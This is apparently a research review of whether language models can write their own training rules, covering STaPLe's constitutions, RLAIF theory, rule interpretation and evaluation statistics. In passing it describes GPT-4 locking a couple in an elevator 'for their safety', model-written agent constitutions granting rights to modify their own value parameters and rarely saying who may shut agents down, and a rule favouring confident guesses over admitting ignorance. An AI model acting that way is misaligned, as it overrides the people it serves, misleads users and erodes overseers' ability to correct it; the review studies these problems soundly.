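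The theory also doesn't protect against a harmful rule. Huang and colleagues note that the rating can come from prompting the model to act as a judge. If the prompt contains a bad rule and the model applies it well, sharpening will concentrate the model on the bad responses that the rule favors.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of explanation from single answers to sets of answers. They define coherence as the joint probability that a model gives to its answers across many questions, where each answer counts as evidence for the others. They prove that, within a certain class of methods, favouring coherent answers gives the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy when the model's pretraining closely matches the process that produced the true answers. They compare this search for coherence with reflective equilibrium, a philosophical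 method in which people adjust their principles and their judgments of particular cases until the two agree. Self-written rules could work in much the same way. But a model's rules and judgments can also be consistent and still wrong throughout, and the guarantee depends on pretraining having made this unlikely.

### The latent value hypothesis

*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) offers the theory closest to Constitutional AI. It proposes that pretraining gives a model a good deal of information about human values, because people write so much about what is harmful, rude or dishonest, but that the model makes little use of this information when it simply continues a text. Under this theory, a constitution's direct questions draw the information out, and training on the resulting judgments leads the model to use it in ordinary responses.

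Young's mathematics treats values as directions in the space of a model's internal activity. Each prompt and response produces a list of numbers h, and the true safety of the response is

S = ⟨h, v\*⟩ + noise

where the angle brackets measure how far h extends in the direction v\*. The model's ordinary responses favour another direction, w. When the model judges responses by a constitution, it favours a third direction, v_c. Training on those judgments changes w to w + λv_c, where λ is larger when the developer penalises departures from the original model less. For small λ, average safety changes by approximately

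λ⟨Σv_c, v\*⟩

where Σ describes how the model's responses vary. If they vary equally in all directions, training improves safety whenever v_c points more towards v\* than away from it.

In Young's example, w overlaps with v\* by only 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, because most pretraining text has nothing to do with safety. A good constitution has an overlap of 0.95, and training on it with λ = 1 raises the model's overlap to 0.63. Training instead on a harmful constitution with an overlap of −0.8 lowers the model's overlap to −0.40, and the model then favours unsafe responses.

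#### What the hypothesis predicts about size

However good the constitution, the result can't exceed what the model has learned about values. Young calls this the encoding quality, ρ, which runs from 0 to 1. With σ for the spread of true safety across responses, training on the model's judgments falls short of training on perfect ones by at least

(1 − ρ)σ / √π

where π is the number 3.14, not a model. Raising ρ from 0.8 to 0.9 would halve this minimum shortfall. If larger models encode values better, they have a higher ceiling.

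That "if" is an assumption, and Young reports no new experiments. The main support comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where switching from the largest judge to a smaller version lowered alignment quality by 4%, and switching to the smallest lowered it by another 11%. A higher ceiling also doesn't guarantee a larger gain. An instruction-tuned model of 70 billion parameters may already use most of what it knows about values in its responses, so it would end up better than a smaller model but might improve less from its own judgments.

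Some evidence suggests that models represent values as directions. Young cites Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction controlled whether the model refused a request. The direction was also present in base models. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) examines ten values in models of up to about 14 billion parameters and finds that directions learned from some conflicts between values partly predict other conflicts. They predict best where helpfulness or autonomy is involved and less reliably between two protective values. In *BACH-V* (2026), measurements of particular values inside several models responded most strongly to texts about those values, but attempts to change how the models understood the abstract values had little effect. A linear model is therefore a reasonable first approximation, though probably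 too simple for difficult conflicts.

#### Harmful rules and moderate ones

Young proves that harmful constitutions exist if pretraining included enough antisocial text for a prompt to draw on. They need not look harmful, and Young suggests that rules about authenticity or not being preachy could favour less safe responses. The theory can't predict which rules would do this, because it doesn't explain how the words of a constitution select a direction. Young therefore recommends testing constitutions by their effects. Using a larger model doesn't prevent the problem, since it may also have learned antisocial values more precisely.

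The theory also breaks down for qualities that are best in moderation, such as formality, assertiveness and detail. A rule asking for more detail improves a model that is too brief but makes a long-winded one worse. This seriously limits self-written rules, because many of them target such qualities, including STaPLe's "Conciseness and Clarity" and "Specificity and Completeness". Such a rule might improve the model in the first round but make it worse by the fourth.

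Young's analysis covers only one round of training. If the constitution keeps selecting the same direction, further rounds should improve the model until it reaches the ceiling. If training changes which direction the constitution selects, the direction could drift, possibly towards harm. Young assumes that the text of the constitution stays the same. When the model rewrites its rules each round, that can also change the direction, so the risk of drift is presumably greater.

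### From right answers to rules

The best measurements of self-improvement come from tasks with right answers, and it is uncertain how well they apply to rules. Larger models seem to be better at judging ordinary quality, as Shi and colleagues found with Llama 3.1, so they should also be better at telling whether a rule has improved a response. But generation improves with size too. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) finds that models that write better open-ended responses also tend to judge them better. That correlation doesn't show how the gap between the two abilities changes with size.

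Matters of taste are harder to judge. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests 14 language models as judges of creative and other subjective writing. On average, they agreed with human preferences 53.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model at the time, scored 48.1%, and reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy. Reward models trained on human preferences did better. If a target model judges rules about style, humour or tact this poorly, filtering by its own judgments will accomplish little, and general progress in reasoning may not fix the problem.

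Writing a rule also differs from applying one. According to Young, a constitution helps because it makes the model answer a direct question about values, which ordinary generation doesn't do. But when the model writes the constitution, ordinary generation has to produce that question. A model that habitually flatters its users might never write a rule against flattery, even if it could recognise flattery when asked. The gap would still exist, but the model wouldn't use it. A short list of broad questions from people might be enough to start the process. The rules would then be less purely self-written but possibly much better.

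Even a model that judged perfectly would have to choose between values that conflict. Young extends the theory to several values and shows that a constitution can improve two at once only if its direction lies within a certain range of angles. If the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness are 60 degrees apart, a third of all directions in their shared plane improve both, but at 150 degrees only a twelfth do. Every other constitution sacrifices at least one. Young concludes that designing a constitution is a normative choice as well as a technical one.

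*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) makes a related distinction between evidence and authority. When a model decides whether a response counts as "harmful", it uses what it learned from its training text to provide evidence of how people use the word. Choosing which principles an AI system should follow is a matter of authority, and a developer might leave that choice to a body that represents the people affected. A larger model could provide better evidence, but its size wouldn't give it any authority to choose the principles.

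Consistent choices also don't show that the model is choosing the right rule. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures how often judges repeat their own verdicts separately from how well they agree with people, since a judge can be perfectly stable and still disagree with everyone. Suppose an assistant is writing to a landlord for a tenant. One rule requires it to press the landlord as hard as the law allows, and another requires it to protect the tenant's relationship with the landlord, who may have to write a reference. Both rules could produce accurate, calm and well-written letters. Even if a large model preferred the first letter every time, that would not settle which rule the assistant should have.

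## What people can check when a model writes the rules

People have to decide which rules an assistant should have, because a model's preferences can't settle that. Written rules at least give them something to read before they decide. A reward model's standards are spread across billions of parameters, but a list of 30 to 50 rules fits on a page or two, and anyone can question, reword or delete any of them. Judging a list also takes less work than writing one. Someone who would never have thought of a rule about legal deadlines can still see that it's a good rule for letters to landlords.

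Ramji and colleagues propose this kind of review for STaPLe. They want the method to run with little human influence, but they think people should analyse the rules in each iteration, after the model has found them and before it trains on them, to catch harmful ones. In their experiments they inspected the lists to set the number of clusters, not to look for harm. Their published constitutions show what a reviewer would read.

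### The published constitutions

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Granite-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 29 | 35 | 49 |
| An entry about style | "Structure and Organization" | "Sensory Imagery and Metaphors" | "Consistent Structure and Flow" |
| An entry about a narrow topic | None | "Recipe Variety" | "Clarify Distinctiveness of Breeds" |
| An entry about ethics or safety | "Avoiding Harm and Sensitivity" | "Privacy and Consent" | "Ethics & Safety" |

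Most of the entries concern style. Conciseness and empathy account for the most training chains in both the Llama and Granite lists, and 22 of Qwen's 49 entries contain the word "clarity" or "clarify". Ramji and colleagues think the emphasis probably comes from the training prompts, many of which asked for summaries or dealt with harmful requests.

By a rough count, one entry in six concerns ethics, safety, honesty or privacy, and these entries are among the vaguest. "Ethics & Safety", for example, does not specify what counts as unsafe or what the model should do about it. None of the 113 entries is about accepting correction from people, presumably because few of the prompts involved it.

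A reviewer could quickly tidy these lists by cutting "Recipe Variety", an odd rule for a general assistant, and merging Llama's three entries about leaving out unnecessary information. But another entry is about adding context and information "when necessary", and the list doesn't rank its entries. A reader can't tell which entry the model would follow when a user asks a short question about a complicated subject.

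### A rule that needs a decision

One rule in Llama's list needs more than tidying. It says the model should give "a plausible yet incomplete answer or an educated guess" when direct information isn't available. Suppose the tenant asks how long the landlord has to return the deposit, and the model doesn't know. On a generous reading, the model replies that the law often sets a deadline of a few weeks, makes clear that this is a guess, and suggests where to check. On a worse reading, it just gives a number, since that answer can also be "plausible".

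STaPLe's method of selecting rules makes the worse reading more of a concern. A quarter of the training prompts were questions about Wikipedia articles, and the filter kept revisions that shared more wording with the reference answer. Since an admission of ignorance shares almost no words with a reference answer and a guess may share a few, the filter would tend to favour guessing. It is conjecture that the rule arose this way, but a reviewer could find out by reading the chains behind it.

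Rewording the rule, perhaps to say that the model must label a guess as a guess, wouldn't add the missing warning to the revisions already in the chains. The exact wording of STaPLe's rules seems to matter little in training, so an edit would probably have little effect unless the model wrote new revisions under the edited rule.

Striking out the rule has a similar problem. It works only if the reviewer also removes the chains labeled with that rule, including any in which the model guessed openly and usefully. Even then, bad guesses could remain in chains with other labels, such as "Directness and Assertiveness".

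#### What clustering hides

About 800 of Llama's chains have the label "Directness and Assertiveness", and the reviewer sees only this medoid, not the rules it replaced. An unusual rule is far from the centre of its cluster, so it won't become the label unless the cluster is very small. The list therefore shows the main themes reasonably well but is a poor guide to the exceptions, which a reviewer looking for harm needs to see.

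Spot checks are of limited help. Suppose 8 of those 800 chains taught the model to hide its uncertainty. A reviewer who read 20 chains at random would miss all eight about 82% of the time, and would have to read about 250 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even reading just 20 chains from each of Llama's 29 clusters would mean reading 580, which would take about 19 hours at two minutes each, and the reviewer would have to do it again in the next iteration. Starting with the rules furthest from each medoid would probably be better, since the clustering program already computes those distances, but it would still miss a harmful rule worded like the harmless ones.

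### How models read a rule

A reviewer may also approve a rule that the model then understands differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 controls an elevator under Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The city is in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who don't seem to know this ask to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their own safety, then released them later, reasoning that keeping them there risked doing more harm than good. The laws forbid a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, so locking the couple in follows from a possible reading of them, though few people would have expected it.

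To measure how often models interpret the same rule differently, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. They asked five models with 27 to 70 billion parameters whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of them. One required the response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other required it to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment.

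These figures overstate the disagreement, because a single dissenting judge is enough for a conversation to count as split. If five judges each departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, independently of one another, they would split on half of the conversations. For the two worst rules, each judge would have to depart from it about a third of the time. The judges disagree partly because many rules have nothing to do with the conversation. For example, it's hard to know whether a soup recipe indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

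Courts have the same difficulty with vague laws, and they use established principles of interpretation to limit it. He et al. turned 12 of these principles into instructions for the models, ranging from a narrow reading of the text to a broad reading of its purpose. Without these instructions, the models mostly leaned towards broad readings, some more than others. For the five most disputed rules, telling all the models to use the same principle usually reduced disagreement, but which principles worked best varied by rule.

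#### Clearer rules with a different meaning

He and colleagues also had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite five disputed rules. Qwen2.5-32B then judged 5,000 conversations under each version, once with each of the 12 principles. The measure of disagreement was entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the 12 readings that gave a particular verdict. H is 0 when all 12 agree and 1 when they split evenly between yes and no. A split of 11 to 1 gives 0.41.

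| Original rule, shortened | Average H | Revised rule, shortened | Average H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Include nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
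| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the old and new versions, and most saw no substantial shift in meaning in these five revisions. But the first three all turn a duty into a prohibition. A neutral summary of the history of slavery arguably breaks the original rule, because it doesn't oppose slavery, but it satisfies the new one. Almost any ordinary conversation satisfies a ban on promoting torture, which probably explains part of the drop in disagreement.

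He et al. acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended. A model that repeatedly rewrote its own rules for consistency might weaken them a little each time, and each edit would look like better drafting. A reviewer who compared only the latest two versions could easily approve every edit, so it would make sense to also compare each version with the original.

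#### Examples as a record of intent

When a law is unclear, judges can look at the debates and documents that led to it. He et al. point out that AI constitutions have no comparable record. STaPLe could provide one with little extra work, because every rule starts with a particular prompt, a draft and a revision. A reviewer would learn more from seeing a few of these examples next to each rule than from reading a longer label.

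OpenAI already uses examples in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), most of them pair a response that complies with one that doesn't, often for a prompt near a difficult boundary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with the previous one and found that many of the new examples had answers that were obvious for several reasons at once. These examples don't show him, or a model, what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. STaPLe's chains could have the same weakness if a reviewer saw only typical ones.

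### Whether the cited rule changed the response

A model trained with STaPLe names a rule before it revises its draft, so the rule looks like an explanation of the revision. To test how well the rule matches the revision, Ramji and colleagues had the judge model Prometheus pick whichever of the draft and revision better reflected the rule. After four iterations, it picked the revision 73% of the time for Llama, 78% for Granite and 82% for Qwen, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the other 18% to 27% of cases, it picked the draft, so the rule poorly described what the model had done.

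A revision can also follow its rule and still change something the rule doesn't mention. In one published example, the prompt asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in under 300 words. Llama's draft is about 320 words long and correctly puts the temple Kinkaku-ji in Kyoto. Llama then names the rule "Conciseness and Clarity" and rewrites the post. The new version no longer separates Kyoto from Tokyo, so the temple appears to be in Tokyo. A reviewer would have no reason to object to a rule about conciseness, and would notice the mistake only by reading the revision closely.

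The reverse happened with Granite's statement about the European Central Bank. The rule was about urgency, so someone who read only the rule wouldn't guess that the real improvement was the two missing words.

Researchers could test how much a rule matters by having the model revise the same draft under another rule, or under none. STaPLe already produces most of the revisions this test needs, because the model tries 16 rules on each weak draft. If revisions under different rules vary no more than repeated revisions under one rule, the rules have little effect. If they differ in the ways the rules describe, a reviewer has better reason to trust the list.

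The problem can also occur with larger models and with rules the model didn't write itself. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right responses in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It has published a set of test scenarios, partly to check whether its models interpret the Spec as it intended. Some risk would remain even if people approved every rule and read every chain, because training data that looks harmless can change a model's behaviour in harmful ways.

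### What models leave out

Reviewers are better at judging what is on a list than at noticing what is missing. *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) provides an example, although the models in the study wrote rules for an imaginary community of AI agents and didn't train on them. In each of 40 sessions, one model played six or seven characters who debated and voted on a constitution. The models came from six families, including DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral, and produced 627 clauses in total.

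Only 13 of the 40 constitutions mentioned people. Even when the scenario gave humans access to the agents' world, fewer than half did. Gemini wrote 18 of the 33 clauses that mentioned people. Of the 49 clauses about agents modifying themselves, 41 granted a right to do so, four restricted it and none banned it. GPT-OSS wrote one of these rights to cover changes to an agent's "value-alignment parameters".

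These results show how much the content of a model-written constitution depends on the instructions. The instructions here asked for the rights and obligations of AI agents and presented humans as visitors to a world that AI owned, so the results don't show what the models would write for an ordinary assistant. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that anyone who wants a constitution to make agents accountable to people has to ask for this explicitly.

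Small details of the procedure mattered too. The software ran the characters in alphabetical order by file name, so the same one spoke first in every session. Nobody had decided that its concerns should count for more, but it supplied 36% of the clauses whose source the researchers could trace, while most of the others supplied about 15% each.

The choice of model also affected what the rules emphasised. Half of the clauses written by the Z-AI family concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% of those written by GPT-OSS. A developer who read only one model's constitution might not realise how different the others were. Having several models draft rules for the same purpose would be an easy way to find omissions, though it wouldn't reveal a subject they all left out.

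Many of the clauses also sounded more complete than they were. Of 86 clauses about shutting down an agent, only 18 specified who could do it. Another 27 required "due process" or a judicial procedure without naming anyone to carry it out. Qwen's "Ethics & Safety" has the same fault, since it names a concern but leaves every decision about it to whoever applies the rule.

### Who writes the rules for deployed models

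The companies with widely used assistants still put people in charge of the text. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of many sections and helped lead the revision. Models therefore contributed to a document that people controlled, though the author list doesn't show which passages, if any, came from a model.

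The constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long, and the software developer Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in its acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergymen. Unlike STaPLe's labels, it gives reasons for its rules. These help human reviewers as well as the model, because a reader who knows a rule's purpose can tell when it has been misapplied.

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as the work of people. Anyone at the company can comment or suggest changes, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Staff may well use models to help draft it, but OpenAI doesn't list a model among the contributors. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI stated when it updated the Spec in October 2026 that it writes the document and sets the boundaries. Developers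 and users direct the models within those boundaries.

Both companies also publish the text so that outsiders can hold them to it. Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and expects all other training and instructions to be consistent with it. A user who sees Claude do something strange can therefore check whether the company intended it. A constitution written by the model itself could serve this purpose only if the developer published it and accepted responsibility for all of it, including the entries that nobody at the company thought of.

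Models could have a formal say in the rules while people make the final decision. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, suggests that Anthropic commit to consulting both Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to announcing publicly whenever it overrides either of them. Outsiders would then see the disagreement.

#### Why not leave it to the model?

OpenAI argues that intelligence alone isn't enough for a model to work out the right behaviour from a goal such as "be helpful and safe", because people disagree about values and greater intelligence doesn't settle which trade-off to make. If that goal were the only rule, people would also have no text in which to debate what the model should refuse to do. OpenAI agrees that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields like mathematics, where answers are right or wrong.

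Kundu and colleagues make a similar point about their own experiment with the rule "do what's best for humanity". They warn that such a short constitution leaves important questions of value to an opaque model. How the model interprets "best for humanity" will depend on its training text in some complicated way, and will probably vary with language and era. A model trained on a general rule may also seem harmless in tests and later fail in ways nobody predicted.

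If a model writing its own rules spelled out what it took "best for humanity" to mean in 50 specific situations, people could see part of its interpretation and correct it. That would be an advantage over giving the model only the broad rule. But a list of 50 labels like "Ethics & Safety" could make things worse, because it would look detailed while leaving the same questions open.

A sensible approach would be for people to write the general values, have models draft rules for particular cases, and check those rules against the values. OpenAI compares the Spec to both a constitution and the case law that interprets it, and models might help draft the case law. In the tenant's case, people would decide how to weigh legal rights against the relationship with the landlord, and a model could then draft rules for late deposits, repairs and references. The developer would still be responsible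 for all the rules, because it chose the model, the prompts and the selection method.

### Which problems grow with the model?

None of these studies measures how the difficulty of reviewing rules changes with the size of the model that writes them. OpenAI argues that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable, act more independently and reach more people. This is plausible, but it concerns only the consequences of a misreading. Larger models may misread rules less often, though a model that can act on a vague rule also has more freedom to decide what the rule means. The judges in the study by He and colleagues came from several model families and covered a fairly narrow range of sizes, so their disagreements can't show whether larger models misread rules less often.

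The evidence on whether revisions match the rules they cite covers only models with up to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen, the share of revisions that reflected the rule better than the draft did rose from 76% to 82% over four iterations. The shares for Llama and Granite peaked in the third iteration and then fell. A larger model would probably score higher because it should be better at following its own rule. It might also be better at finding a plausible rule to cite for a change it would have made anyway, which would also raise the score. Distinguishing between these explanations would require changing the rule and checking whether the revision changes too.

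A larger model needn't produce a longer list of rules. Qwen, the smallest of the three models, produced the longest one, and people can set the number of entries through the clustering. A larger model's rules are more likely to be hard to check because they depend on knowledge the reviewer doesn't have. One of Qwen's entries is "Clarity and Specificity in Medical Conditions", which anybody could approve. If a larger model replaced it with forty exact rules about when to advise a patient to stop taking a drug, they would be far less ambiguous, but most reviewers couldn't tell whether they were correct. Doctors could, but paying them to check every rule in every iteration would use up some of the labour the method was meant to save. An AI assistant might help a lay reviewer, as it helped the participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiments, but those participants were answering questions,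 and the reviewer would also have to notice which rules were missing.

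## What would count as success at 70 billion parameters

The claim that self-written rules "work" at 70 billion parameters is too vague to test. It could mean at least four things, and one experiment might support some of them but not others.

| Claim | Comparison that tests it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The 70B model improves | The trained model against the instruction-tuned model it started from | Judges don't prefer the trained model |
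| The rules cause the improvement | Self-written rules against shuffled rules and no rules | The other versions improve as much |
| The method works as well on a larger model | The share of errors removed at 70B and at 8B | The larger model removes a clearly smaller share |
| The model stays honest and safe | Tests on subjects the rules don't mention | The trained model does clearly worse than the original |

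### The experiment

Researchers could isolate the effect of size by running the same procedure on models of different sizes from one family. Llama 3.1 includes models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 includes models of 7, 32 and 72 billion. Ramji and colleagues have already trained the 8-billion Llama model and the 7-billion Qwen model, so a new team could check its setup against their results. The 32-billion Qwen model would help show whether a difference between the 7-billion and 72-billion models is part of a trend.

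All the models should get the same prompts, reference answers and number of iterations. They should also train on the same number of chains, because a larger model's first responses may pass the filter more often, leaving fewer chains to train on. But the team should tune the learning rate separately for each size, on prompts that it doesn't use in the final test, because a rate that works well at 8 billion parameters may work badly at 70 billion.

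The experiment would compare rules written by the target model, by people, and by a stronger model with two controls, shuffled rules and no rules. With shuffled rules, the model revises each draft under a rule it wrote for a different prompt, so it might revise the tenant's letter under a rule about recipes. With no rules, it revises each draft 16 times and keeps the best attempt. STaPLe lacked this second control, and without it nobody can tell whether the rules improved the responses or some revisions were better by chance.

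If self-written rules beat shuffled ones, the model gains from matching a rule to the prompt. If the two do equally well but both beat using no rules, any sensible advice may be enough, which is quite possible given how general many of STaPLe's rules are. If all three do equally well, the gains came from having 16 attempts. Comparing these results with those from human-written rules would show whether it is worth having the model write its own, and testing the stronger model's rules would show how much better rules could help.

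Each version should run both with and without reference answers, which makes ten versions per size. Without references, the model would write rules from the prompt and its draft alone and choose the best revision itself. Only this condition tests self-improvement without an outside signal during training. Training the 8B and 70B models on each other's rules would also help separate skill at writing rules from skill at following them.

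### How many test prompts it takes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample of all the questions it could have contained. A win rate p on n prompts then has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

and the true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one. To compare two models, researchers also need enough prompts to notice a real difference. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ, they need about

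n = 7.85 · d / Δ²

prompts, where d is the share of prompts on which the two models get different results. *PolyRoute* (2026) uses the same formula with a stricter limit on false alarms. Two unrelated win rates near 50% differ on half the prompts, so detecting a difference of 3 points between two model sizes takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.03², or about 4,360 prompts per size.

| Test prompts | Standard error at a 50% win rate | Smallest difference between two sizes that a test would detect 80% of the time |
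|---|---|---|
| 80 (MT-Bench) | 5.6 points | 22 points |
| 250 (the SAMI experiments) | 3.2 points | 12.5 points |
| 541 (IFEval) | 2.1 points | 8.5 points |
| 805 (AlpacaEval) | 1.8 points | 7.0 points |
| 4,360 | 0.8 points | 3.0 points |

Comparing two versions of the same model on the same prompts is easier, because they will often get the same result. If their results differ on a quarter of the prompts, 2,180 prompts are enough.

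The prompts have to be independent, so rewording a few hundred to make more would not work. Miller found that on one reading benchmark, where many questions concern the same passage, the correct standard error was three times the usual estimate. Suitable prompts are available. Ramji and colleagues collected 100,000 and used 80,000 over four iterations, leaving 20,000 that none of their models trained on.

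More prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs. *PolyRoute* recommends that anyone claiming a gain of a few points repeat the training with several random seeds, and three runs of each version seems a reasonable minimum here. The team should also name its main comparisons in advance. Ten versions make 45 possible pairs, and about two would look significant by chance even if the versions were equally good. When *evalci* (2026) corrected a public leaderboard for this, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant.

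#### Applying this to the published results

STaPLe's gains of about nine points on AlpacaEval are much larger than the noise. The standard error of such a difference is about 2.3 points on 805 prompts, and Ramji and colleagues reduced the noise further by averaging over five runs. The evidence that stating rules helped is weaker. In iteration 4, STaPLe led the version without rules in its training text by 1.6 to 2.8 points, or roughly one standard error. It led for all three models, which makes chance less likely, but the three results aren't independent because the models answered the same prompts. The drops in iteration 4 for Llama and Granite were also no larger than one standard error. Comparing scores prompt by prompt would give smaller standard errors and might settle whether stating rules helped and whether the drops were real.

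Results on MT-Bench are far less certain because it has only 80 prompts. When Prometheus judged how well Granite's responses followed their rules, Granite's win rate rose from 72.5% to 73.8% in the last iteration. That is an increase from 58 prompts to 59, which Ramji and colleagues warn could be noise.

The SAMI run at 70 billion parameters used 250 prompts, enough to show that win rates of 60% to 68% were better than chance. But a comparison with a smaller model would probably have missed any difference under 12 points, so Fränken and colleagues couldn't have told whether the method weakened as models grew, even if they had given the smaller models the same task.

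Long-video question answering has the same problem. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) calculates that tests with 200 questions could reliably detect only differences of at least 8 to 10 points, while the gains reported in that field were between 1 and 5 points.

### Ceiling effects

A strong model has less room to improve, so the fair way to judge training is by the share of errors it removes, as in the relative gap that Song and colleagues use. If training raises an 8B model's score on a test from 60% to 68% and a 70B model's from 85% to 88%, it has removed a fifth of each model's errors.

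The share of errors removed is harder to measure in the larger model. Suppose the 70B model corrects 6% of its answers and spoils 3%, while the 8B model corrects 14% and spoils 6%. With 541 prompts, the 95% margin of error on the share removed is about 17 percentage points for the 70B model and 9 for the 8B model. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two shares would take about 4,060 prompts per model size.

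This measure requires a test that clearly defines an error. IFEval would suit it, because a program can check whether a response has the required length or avoids commas. Win rates don't work, because a model that wins 60% of comparisons hasn't made errors in the other 40%.

Win rates have a different ceiling, which comes from the judge. If a judge picks the better response with probability a, a true win rate of w shows up as

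aw + (1 − a)(1 − w)

If the judge is right 75% of the time, a true win rate of 70% will be measured as about 60%. If the larger model's responses differ more subtly and the judge is right only 65% of the time, the same true win rate will be measured as about 56%. The method would then seem to weaken with size even though only the judging had become harder. People should therefore check the judge's accuracy separately at each size.

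### Choosing judges

A judge may also favour responses from its own model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four families, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 at about 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each family's responses, they compared the support from a judge in the same family with the support from the other judges. No judge assessed its own responses. All four families favoured their own, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma.

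A judge's bias toward its own model family is easy to overestimate. Comparing a Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families gives a bias of 16 points, but much of that gap exists because Qwen's responses were better.

This bias could affect comparisons that test self-written rules, even though the trained and original models belong to the same family and would seem to get the same bonus. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favour text that is predictable to them, and that this statistically accounts for much of the family effect. Training a model on its own selected responses may make its writing more predictable to other models in its family. A judge from that family could then prefer the trained model for reasons unrelated to quality.

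Precise criteria don't remove self-preference bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) had 12 models judge whether responses met IFEval's instructions, which a program could verify. Eleven were more likely to overlook a failure in their own response than in an unrelated model's, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. The bias was worst when judges compared two responses directly, which is how most studies of model-written rules measure success. Hiding the models' names hardly helps either, since *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found in a medical test that names accounted for only about 8% of the bias.

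The size and even the direction of the bias vary between studies. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to control for quality and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own responses, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than other judges were, the opposite of what Awuni and colleagues found. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference, and *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a standard amount.

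It is safer to choose judges from several model families unrelated to the target model, the stronger rule writer or the source of the reference answers. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from different families reduces the bias without eliminating it. The judges should see the prompt and the two responses but not the rule, so that they judge general quality rather than obedience to the rule. They should also see each pair in both orders, because 55% of verdicts in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues changed when the responses swapped places.

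Some of the judges need to be people. On the items where two human annotators agreed, the panel in that experiment matched their verdict 57% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched it 42% of the time. The annotators agreed on only two-thirds of all items, so several people should judge each pair. If people and models disagree about which version won, the experiment hasn't shown an improvement.

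### Honesty and safety outside the rules

A model could become more helpful by its own rules but worse in ways the rules don't cover. For example, Llama's rule about giving "an educated guess" might raise its helpfulness score while making it more likely to invent facts. The team should choose the honesty and safety tests before training, then read the rules and set aside any test on a subject the rules mention. If the model wrote a rule about privacy, a privacy test would show only whether the model follows that rule.

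For honesty, the test could include questions the model can't answer, and count confident wrong answers separately from admissions of ignorance. For safety, it should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a model can look safer just by refusing more. It should also check whether the model accepts correction, a subject missing from all three of STaPLe's published constitutions.

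These tests need to be large because failures are rare. If a model produces no harmful responses to 80 prompts, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, yet the true failure rate could be as high as 3.7%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such formulas usually understate the uncertainty on small benchmarks, and they recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. With no failures in 300 prompts, researchers could be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

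"No significant decline" is also a weak result unless the test could have detected one. If the original model fails 5% of the time, ruling out a rise of two percentage points takes about 1,470 prompts for each model.

### What it would cost

The number of generations hardly depends on model size, but the computation for each one grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A 70B run therefore takes about nine times as much computation as an 8B run.

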